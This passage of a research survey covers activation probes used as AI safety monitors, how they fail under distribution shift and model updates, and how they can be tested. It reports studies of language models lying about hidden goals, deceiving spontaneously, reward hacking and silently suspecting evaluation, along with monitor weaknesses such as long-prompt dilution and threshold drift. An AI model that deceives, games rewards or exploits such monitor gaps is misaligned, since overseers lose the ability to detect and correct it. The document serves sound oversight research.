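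| | Chemistry is 10% of harmless requests | Chemistry is 50% of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Chemistry questions flagged | 27 | 135 |
| Other harmless requests flagged | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 72% | 39% |

Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the feature fires, and that ablating the feature makes it answer. Ablation then has the same effect on any given prompt before and after the school arrives. "This feature causes refusal" is still accurate, and the feature still predicts refusal, but it is now much worse at predicting whether the user means harm. No experiment on the model could have revealed this, because only the users changed.

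AUROC would fall only modestly, from 0.93 to 0.87 for a feature that is either on or off, because the monitor still catches 90 percent of harmful requests while its false alarm rate rises from 3.9 to 15.5 percent. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common harm is. If chemistry stays at 10 percent of harmless requests but only one request in a hundred is harmful, AUROC remains 0.93 while the share of flags that are correct falls from 72 to 19 percent.

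Bayes' rule handles that last case correctly, since only the frequency of harmful requests has changed. At the school, one in ten requests is still harmful, so if the researcher has recorded only whether each request was harmful, the formula would again give 72 percent, this time incorrectly. The researcher at the school has to know that chemistry matters and count the chemistry questions, just as the researcher who ablated the harm feature had to count requests with coded wording.

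### Where an intent to deceive belongs

Deception is harder to place in the causal chain because the model itself does the deceiving. If the model has anything like an intent to deceive, that state arises between the prompt and the output. Features that represent pressure to lie would be causes of that state, while features active during the lie might be its effects. A deception probe could therefore be doing causal or anticausal prediction, depending on the layer and token it reads.

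*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these positions in Llama 3.1 70B. Each scenario gave the model a fact and a question about it. In some scenarios the system prompt told the model to deceive, and in others it only gave it a reason to. A judge model decided which of the uninstructed answers were deceptive.

Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98 percent accurate on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception was 89 percent accurate on spontaneous deception. These figures average the accuracy on honest and deceptive answers. Most of this gap exists because spontaneous deception is harder to detect. Even probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception scored 93 percent on the spontaneous kind, compared with 100 percent on the instructed kind. Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to name the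 type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples identified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions.

Probing and steering worked best at different tokens. At the last token of the prompt, a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53 percent accurate, barely above chance. Yet the most effective steering directions came from that token. In scenarios without an instruction to deceive, the average fabrication score was 6 out of 100. Adding the instructed-deception direction raised it to 85, and the spontaneous-deception direction raised it to 46.

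One possible explanation is that the model often hasn't settled on a lie before it starts to answer, so there is little to detect. Once the answer is under way, the activations also reflect the words already written, which makes the lie easier to detect but delays the warning. Luikham rescaled every direction to the same length, which helps explain the steering result. After rescaling, a difference between honest and deceptive cases that is too small to classify single prompts can still steer the model strongly. The steering was strong enough that even random directions turned 35 percent of fabricated answers honest, compared with 97 percent for the instructed direction and 86 percent for the spontaneous one.

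Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent in *Telling FIBS* by looking for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if the context gives clear evidence for it, if the model says it once the pressure to lie is gone, or if the model had to learn it to do well in training.

In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used two specially trained models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one was lying. They removed the models' written reasoning, which left transcripts with the same structure, and a probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. They had trained the probe mainly on falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation, so it transferred substantially beyond its training data. A monitor that saw only the visible denials could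 not have told which model was lying.

Here the model's training as well as the prompt caused the activations, but the probe still inferred a cause from its effects. It could therefore confuse a lie with something else that has similar effects. In this test, for instance, recognizing a familiar goal might produce activations much like those produced by lying about it.

### Honest text that sets off deception probes

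In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) looked for such confusions in two probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built for Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was trained on pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-played scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues ran both on text that might look deceptive but misleads nobody.

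Both probes flagged between 87 and 100 percent of sarcastic remarks, answers in a game of "wrong answers only", and lines the model recited as an actor in rehearsal. They flagged fewer than 36 percent of the answers the model gave as a visiting alien and of the deceptive lines it paraphrased or translated. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96 percent of the answers and the other probe only 4 percent.

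Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes may respond to role-play, to false statements or to deception as a topic. None of these alone explains the pattern. The alien was also a role, and the translations contained the same sort of lie as the recitals. Whatever the probes detect, they would be much less reliable on a site for amateur actors, for the same reason the harm feature was less reliable in a school.

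The results also depend on what counts as deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie as any statement that contradicts what the model would consistently say as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By that definition, a model playing a medieval physician lies when it states the physician's false beliefs, but Gupta and colleagues labelled a medieval peasant's false beliefs honest. A probe that satisfied one definition would fail many test cases based on the other. Von Klinski and colleagues defend their definition on safety grounds, because a user receives the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it. Experiments on activations can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what a monitor should flag.

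von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, pairing ordinary correct answers with answers from 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They then tested eight existing probes. Many failed, especially when both the true and the false answer followed the instruction to play the character. Without that precaution, a probe could succeed just by noticing the instruction.

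Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests to find out whether the probes were tracking truth or something that usually accompanies it. In one, the false answer was the more likely continuation of the text. In another, the character privately believed the false answer. In the third, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

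A new linear probe passed all three. It was trained on elementary facts, including cases where the true answer conflicted with an instruction. This supports the view that varied data matter most, since the improvement came from adding this contrast to the training data and required no experiments on the model's activations.

### Truth and the answer the task calls for

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the confusion between truth and compliance in a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either one.

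With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Exchanging the positive and negative labels reverses every comparison that an AUROC counts, so

$$\text{AUROC for the prescribed answer} = 1 - \text{AUROC for the truth}.$$

Jayabahu trained copies of Gemma 2 9B by rewarding them for playing the game well, and they learned to lie to rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, a final-layer probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or erased it.

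Testing on familiar data couldn't have exposed the problem. In another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on one version of the prompt with a probe carried over from a different version. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the first probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986.

Besides the better contrast, the probe trained on both groups had the advantage of about twice as many examples, including rivals, which the developer of a real monitor may not have. It may also have been reading a copy of the value stated in the prompt, because the data separated truth from the prescribed answer but not from the number given in the prompt. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers, probes trained on the stated value scored as low as 0.282 in one case, although newly trained probes reached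 1.000.

Steering gave the opposite ranking of the two probes. At layer 32 of a model instructed to deceive rivals, Jayabahu added different amounts of each probe's direction and measured the share of truthful answers to rivals when the secret value was 1. That share ranged from 16 to 93 percent with the ally-only probe's direction, but only from 37 to 52 percent with the direction from the better truth probe.

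A possible explanation is that the secret value belongs to the situation, while the prescribed answer is closer to the output in the chain. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer should therefore be good for changing what the model does but bad for finding out what is true. The experiment can't confirm this, because adding the same amount of a direction on every trial might just bias the model towards answering 1.

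### Features a probe reads and features the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. A published truth probe still distinguished true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used an SAE to find out which features the probe relied on and whether the model relied on them too.

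They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and again by how much a tiny change in the feature would move the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. That overlap is small, but chance would give fewer than one shared feature.

Ablating the 54 features common to two longer lists changed the model's answer on 27 percent of statements. Features that only the probe relied on changed it on 6 percent, and random features on 1 percent. A comparison of equal numbers of features is fairer and gives a smaller gap. The averages for sets of 16 were:

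| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by match with the probe and by how strongly they are active | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features that best matched the probe's direction influenced the probe much more than the answers. But removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so the model did not ignore what the probe was reading. Removing 16 features chosen partly by how active they were had almost the same effect. The probe's weights alone are therefore not enough to judge a feature's importance. The sensitivity ranking alone was no better, so a feature that looks important under tiny changes may matter little when removed.

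The influential features did not act as a switch for honesty either. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 shared features on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent.

The study doesn't show which features would work better on new data. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, where ablating shared features changed 12.2 percent of answers and ablating probe-only features changed 8.5 percent. But both halves came from the same datasets and used the same deceptive instruction. The researchers also didn't build separate detectors from the two groups of features. If detectors built from shared features lost less accuracy on new subjects or instructions than detectors built from probe-only features, that would be direct evidence for preferring features the model uses.

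Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between reading and steering in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but the model still made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things. Adding the average difference between activations for the two kinds of question made the model refuse less often. One SAE feature fired on unfamiliar names, but amplifying it by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals.

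The direction that did make the model refuse was a poor detector, with an AUROC of about 0.7. When Galeone and colleagues removed one of the detecting directions, the model's next-word prediction barely changed, which suggests that later layers made little use of it. Their invented names were mostly easy to spot, so perfect detection may overstate how well the model represents the limits of its knowledge.

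Galeone and colleagues tried to predict such gaps by measuring the angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction, but the method didn't work. Two of their directions both detected invented names almost perfectly, yet were nearly at right angles to each other. Because many directions can serve the same function, the angle to any one of them is not very informative.

### When reading and steering agree

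Galeone and colleagues also found a behaviour that one direction both predicts and controls. When Gemma 2 2B produces data in JSON format, it normally wraps the data in marks that set off computer code. A single direction, taken from the model's output weights, indicated whether the marks were coming. Adding that direction with enough strength removed them every time, while none of 100 random directions had that effect. The agreement makes sense because the target was the output itself, so the direction was detecting the start of what it controlled.

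A more demanding case would link something in the outside world to the model's behaviour. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained SAEs on a small model that plans a car's path from one front camera, the car's recent motion and its intended route. They edited camera images to turn a green light red, or add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and measured how each feature changed. Separately, they amplified each feature and measured how much harder the car would brake on the planned path.

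If the same features detect a reason to stop and cause braking, the two measurements should agree. The direction of the effect matched in 61 percent of cases, where chance would give about half, but the correlation was 0.172, which accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to the edits don't have a clear corresponding effect on braking.

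The experiment's design is more useful than the size of its result. Editing the image while holding everything else fixed tests how the situation affects the activations, and steering tests how the activations affect the output. Most intervention-based descriptions are based only on the second kind of test.

### Whether a detector has to be a control handle

A person building a monitor can reply that none of these gaps matters, because a feature can be an excellent sign of a harmful request without influencing the model. Similarly, a fever helps a doctor diagnose malaria, even though bringing down the fever doesn't cure it. Gupta and colleagues agree that failed steering doesn't refute a feature's usefulness for detection, although they write that it does weaken claims about mechanism.

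A direction can recognize requests without influencing the model's output. If Galeone and colleagues had kept only directions that could steer the model, they would have discarded a perfect detector and kept a mediocre one. Influence on the output also doesn't guarantee good detection. The refusal direction that Karlekar and colleagues tested on Gemma-2B controlled refusals well but detected harmful prompts no better than chance. In the chemistry example, the feature had complete control over refusal, but most of its flags were wrong after the school arrived.

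The reply is weaker when the monitor is meant to detect something the model itself does. The variables that Huang and colleagues located by patching often predicted mistakes on altered prompts better than ordinary probes did, as one would expect when the monitored behaviour is downstream of those variables. A signal that no later layer uses might vanish while the model's behaviour stays the same, or persist after the behaviour has changed, as the harmfulness signal reportedly did in models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests.

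Causal evidence for a detector of harmful requests should therefore come from experiments on the prompt, much like those Gagvani and colleagues ran on images. A researcher could change a request's purpose while keeping its subject, for example by writing a question about mixing cleaning products first as someone worried about fumes and then as someone who wants to hurt a flatmate. The researcher could also change the subject while keeping the purpose, to test whether the feature responds to the subject instead. A feature that responds only to the change of subject is a chemistry feature, whatever its effect on refusals. These edits would show what activates the feature, but measuring how often users ask about chemistry would require a sample of the new traffic.

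## What a safety monitor must show before it is trusted on new data

Recognizing a request and predicting an action require inference in opposite causal directions, so strong evidence for one kind of monitor may provide little support for the other. Developers therefore need to state what a monitor is for before they test it. Most of their claims are that the monitor detects a kind of request, predicts something the model will do, or reads a state inside the model, such as a belief that its own answer is false.

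### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Target | Shifts it must survive | Observational evidence | Interventional evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a kind of request | Whether a request fits a written definition, such as "asks for help in harming someone" | New languages, subjects, prompt lengths and mixes of users; model updates | Misses and false alarms in each environment, at the threshold in use | Edit the purpose of a request but keep its subject, then do the reverse. The score should follow the purpose. |
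| Predicts an action | What the model goes on to do, such as refusing or deleting a file | New tasks, tools and system prompts; model updates | Scores recorded before the action, compared with what the model then did | Ablate or patch the feature on prompts from each environment. The action should change. |
| Reads an inner state | A state with an agreed test, such as "believes that its answer is false" | New topics, roles and motives; model updates | Scores on cases where the state and its usual signs come apart, such as acting and honest mistakes | Change what the model believes but keep its answer the same. The score should follow the belief. |

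All three require observational evidence, because only labelled cases show how often a monitor is wrong. Interventions help a developer judge whether those error rates will hold on data where nobody has measured them.

Inner states are the hardest to test because nobody can look up the right answer. Suppose one prompt tells the model that a box is empty and another tells it that the box contains a coin. In both cases the experimenter makes the model answer "The box is empty." Only the second answer is a lie, so a lie detector should score it higher. But a detector that responded only to a mismatch between the answer and the prompt would also pass. The developer therefore also needs cases such as an actor reading a false line, where the statement is false but not a lie. Several deception probes have already failed on such cases.

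Developers sometimes combine these claims. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, and describes probes that detect this conduct. People can often tell from the transcript whether a model exploited a flaw, but whether it knew it was doing so is a question about its inner state. Cases where a model exploited a flaw by accident would help to separate the two, because a probe for the conduct should flag them and a probe for the knowledge should not.

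### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 300 harmful requests and it catches them all. If its true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no misses would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

If the monitor has no misses in 300 cases, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 1 percent. In general, no misses in $n$ cases gives a bound of roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 cases without a miss. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

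This calculation assumes that the developer drew the cases independently from the environment in question. Three hundred rewordings of thirty requests would provide much less evidence. The bound also applies only to that environment. Suppose all 300 requests were in English, and a tenth of the harmful requests at a new site are in Swahili. If the monitor misses half of those, its miss rate at the new site is at least 5 percent.

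Testing ten environments this way takes 3,000 harmful requests. To be 95 percent confident that all ten bounds hold at once, the developer needs about 5,300, or 530 from each environment. Once the developer has an error rate for each type of request, they can use the transport formula to estimate the overall error rate for a new mix of the same types.

Even a very low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a monitor that checks ten million harmless messages raises 10,000 false alarms. If there are also 1,000 harmful messages and the monitor catches 990 of them, only 9 percent of the messages it flags are harmful. Reviewing every flagged message at five minutes each would take more than 900 hours.

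Harmless messages are plentiful, so measuring false alarms is usually much easier than measuring misses. Error bounds estimated from the developer's sample don't cover people who try to evade the monitor, since they can write requests unlike any in that sample.

### Monitoring Gemini for hacking requests

Google DeepMind has used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Such requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes, which was done with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

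Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested the probes on data that differed from the training data. The ordinary test prompts, for example, came from a different Google product and were all about coding. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a judge:

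| Test | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| False alarms, long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
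| Misses, attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose it gives 10 to each of the 50 tokens in a hacking request and −1 to every other token. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is 0.1, just above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but in a prompt that long, the other tokens together still outweigh the request.

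The selected probe instead takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. A window inside the hacking request scores 10 however long the rest of the prompt is. But a longer text is more likely to contain a harmless passage that scores highly. One design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts.

More varied training data also solved the problem. When Kramár and colleagues trained the attention probe on long prompts, it missed only 1.3 percent of the attacks in them, but training cost 22 times as much. They made these improvements by changing the probe's design and training data, without using interventions to choose features. This fits the view that varied data matter most, but a good monitor also needs more than a good description of a feature. The linear probe in the example scored every token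 correctly and failed because of how it combined the scores.

Training a monitor on examples from an environment does not guarantee that it will work there. The training data included attacks spread over several turns, yet the selected probe missed about a quarter of such attacks in the test.

A developer who looked only at the overall error would not notice this weakness. Kramár and colleagues calculated it as a weighted average of the error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The selected probe's overall error was 2.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.0 percent. These weights suit a service where attacks are rare, but a developer mainly worried about attacks over several turns would need the separate error rates.

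The false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent would mean 70,000 false flags on ten million coding prompts. One way to handle this many is to use the probe's result for clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every prompt to Flash.

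### Training on a handful of examples

Developers can collect hacking requests fairly easily, but they may have only a few confirmed examples of a model deceiving its users. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes work when positive examples are scarce. They trained probes to detect spam in Enron emails, using Gemma 2 9B, and to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B.

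Probes trained on one to ten positive examples did better with all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) than with only as many negatives as positives. The average AUROC of the five best probe designs rose by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 or more positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared.

The extra negatives were less useful on a new source. On Enron emails, they raised the share of spam that the probes caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate by about nine percentage points. On text messages, they lowered it by about three points. All the extra negatives were emails, so they may have taught the probes more about ordinary email than about spam in general.

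Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam. Doubling the number of positive examples this way worked about as well as doubling the number of real ones. Using the model to multiply the positive examples by ten or twenty made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the model's writing style.

A handful of examples may be enough to train a probe, but testing it takes far more. If a developer holds back ten confirmed cases of deception for testing and the probe catches them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure performance properly because they had many more labelled examples than they used for training. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, as they acknowledge, and subtler misconduct may need more examples.

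### When the developer updates the model

The model behind a monitor can change even when the prompts stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of each model. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and private information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

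Some updates only quantized the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. These did little damage. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9 percent of 840 tests and never ended up below 0.70. Other updates fine-tuned the model using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. AUROC then fell by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of tests, and in 54 percent when Duan combined LoRA with quantization. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended up below 0.70.

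The damage also depended on what the monitor was meant to detect. Across all the updates, a fall of at least 0.05 occurred in 57 percent of tests for private information, 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones. A developer therefore can't conclude that the other monitors still work because one does.

Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and the new probes typically recovered 98 percent of the lost AUROC. This suggests that fine-tuning had usually moved the signal to a different direction without erasing it.

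Duan's least demanding repair uses no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. The old probe then runs on the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70, which was Duan's standard for success. That standard is lenient for a safety monitor, but recovery was often nearly complete. For private information, the repaired probes had average AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

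### Thresholds that fail while AUROC holds

A monitor in use needs a threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold chosen. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the threshold to flag 1 percent of them. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the monitor will flag about 9 percent of harmless prompts, while AUROC stays the same.

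In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in 18 comparisons of public models before and after updates. They set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts before the update and did not change it afterwards. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

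A developer who checked only AUROC would have missed two problems that arose when Mistral models changed. False alarms rose most when Mistral 7B went from its basic version to one trained to follow instructions, from 1.0 to 15.1 percent, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. On ten million harmless messages, that would mean about 1.5 million flags instead of 100,000. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts caught from 74 to 37 percent, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

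Eight of the ten increases were in one group of nine comparisons, which all started from a basic model. The other two were in a second group of nine, which mostly covered updates to models already trained to follow instructions. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they can't say whether the kind of update caused the difference.

AUROC held up well here but often fell in Duan's tests, which may be due to differences in method. Shire and Kim used the layer that worked best before each update and averaged activations over many tokens. Duan tested six fixed layers and read only the last token, which may be more fragile. Shire and Kim also found larger drops in AUROC, of up to 0.106, at other layers.

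The simplest repair is to keep a set of harmless prompts, score them again on the updated model, and choose a new threshold. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-alarm rate returned to within 2 percent of its target. The new threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the Mistral example with the largest increase, the monitor caught 40 percent of harmful prompts before the update and 35 percent after it with the new threshold.

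The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic, and there have to be enough of them. With 1,000 prompts, a 1 percent threshold is set at about the tenth-highest score, so it depends heavily on a few unusual prompts. The true false-alarm rate could easily be from 0.5 to 1.7 percent.

The threshold still needs to be checked after mapping the new activations back to the old ones, as Duan did. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map in 27 settings each. Both maps preserved the probes' ability to rank prompts, but the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 settings with one map and in 13 with the other.

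### Repeating an intervention after an update

The result of intervening on a feature depends on where the model represents it and how later layers use it. Fine-tuning can change both, and Duan's results suggest that changes in where the model represents a feature are common.

In the earlier example of a request about poisoning a dog, the harm feature had a value of 0.9, and the model refused because this was above 0.5. Ablating the feature made it answer. Now suppose fine-tuning turns the feature's direction by 60 degrees and changes nothing else about how the model decides. A researcher who ablates the old direction removes only a quarter of the feature's value, because

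$$0.9\,(1-\cos^2 60^\circ) = 0.9 \times 0.75 \approx 0.68.$$

This is still above 0.5, so the model refuses with or without the ablation. The researcher might conclude that the harm feature no longer causes refusal, when the feature has only moved.

Fine-tuning could instead leave the feature where it was and change the later layers so they no longer use it. Training a new probe can't reveal this, because the information would still be there.

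The developer therefore has to find the feature again in the updated model and repeat the intervention. A map between the old and new activations could help locate it, but even a map that fits well doesn't guarantee that the new direction has the same effect. The developer should reuse the original prompts and, if the intervention involves steering, the same steering strength. With 300 prompts, a measured fall of 60 percentage points in refusals has a margin of error of about six points, which is precise enough to detect a large change.

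For a monitor that detects requests, the developer should also repeat the tests that edit each request's purpose and subject. This takes little work because the edited prompts already exist and only need new scores.

### Rounding errors and changed text

A model's activations can differ slightly between runs even when the model has not been updated. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the number format and on how many requests a server processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often these differences change a probe's classification. The probes detected spam or classified film reviews as positive or not, using activations from three models with four to eight billion parameters.

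When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076 percent of verdicts changed. At that rate, 7,600 verdicts in ten million would change, but the changes went equally in both directions and mostly involved scores very close to the threshold.

The differences were larger once the models generated text. In a common 16-bit number format, changing the number of requests processed together (the batch size) changed the first generated token for 2.1 percent of texts. By the twentieth token, the two runs had diverged for 25 percent of texts. Across number formats and batch sizes, the probe's classification changed in 12.9 percent of cases where the generated text had diverged, compared with at most 0.15 percent where it matched.

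The correct verdict depended only on the original message or review, so whenever two verdicts differed, one of them was wrong. But if a monitor predicts the model's actions, a changed verdict might be correct, because the model may be about to act differently. A developer testing such a monitor should use the same number format and server settings as in normal use, and compare each score with the action from the same run.

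### Carrying a probe to another model

Developers might also want to reuse a monitor when they replace a model altogether. They can't directly reuse an ordinary probe, because the new model's activations may have a different size and its directions won't have the same meanings. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by describing each activation by its relation to a fixed set of example texts called anchors.

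They run the same 300 or 600 anchors through every model. For a new text, they join the activations from all the layers into one long vector $u$ and do the same for each anchor to get $v$. Each input to the probe is then an angle,

$$\arccos\left(\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right).$$

This is a little like locating a town by its distances from known cities. The probe receives one number per anchor, regardless of the model's size. To use the probe on another model, the developer only needs to run the unlabelled anchors through that model.

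Bakker and Louizos tested these probes on trivia, safety and mathematics. When they used labelled data from other models to help choose which probe to transfer, the probes kept on average 85 to 99 percent of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5. On the safety dataset BeaverTails, AUROC was 0.949 for a probe trained on the same model and 0.864 for one transferred from another model.

Some transfers failed badly. A transferred probe for predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUROC of 0.524, close to chance, on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. A probe trained directly on that model reached about 0.785, so the information was available but the transferred probe failed to detect it. Transfer to the same model gave excellent results on trivia, so success on one task does not guarantee success on another.

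Transferred probes did worse still when the data changed along with the model. The safety probes had an AUROC of 0.651 when transferred from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations, and 0.796 in the other direction. Performance also dropped more when Bakker and Louizos measured detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. A transferred probe can save a developer much of the work of training one, but the developer needs labelled examples from the new model to detect a failure like the one on GPT-OSS.

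### Monitors that describe activations in words

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is concern that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make their written reasoning less useful for oversight.

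Lindsey says this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about AI monitoring in general, noting that many techniques are new and that researchers understand little about how well they work.

The natural language autoencoders described earlier read activations directly by translating them into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They then checked findings like this with other methods, including changing the prompts.

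Investigators can do that for a few important findings, but a monitor reading millions of conversations must usually work without such checks. Its developer would need to know how often the descriptions mention a danger that isn't there. If descriptions falsely mentioned a plan to deceive in one harmless conversation in a thousand, ten million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. The developer could require the same claim to appear at several neighbouring tokens, since repeated claims are more often true. But this might miss a plan that shows up only briefly, so the developer would have to measure misses again under the stricter rule. The tool also learns to describe the activations of one version of a model, so updating the model could change the rates of both false alarms and misses.
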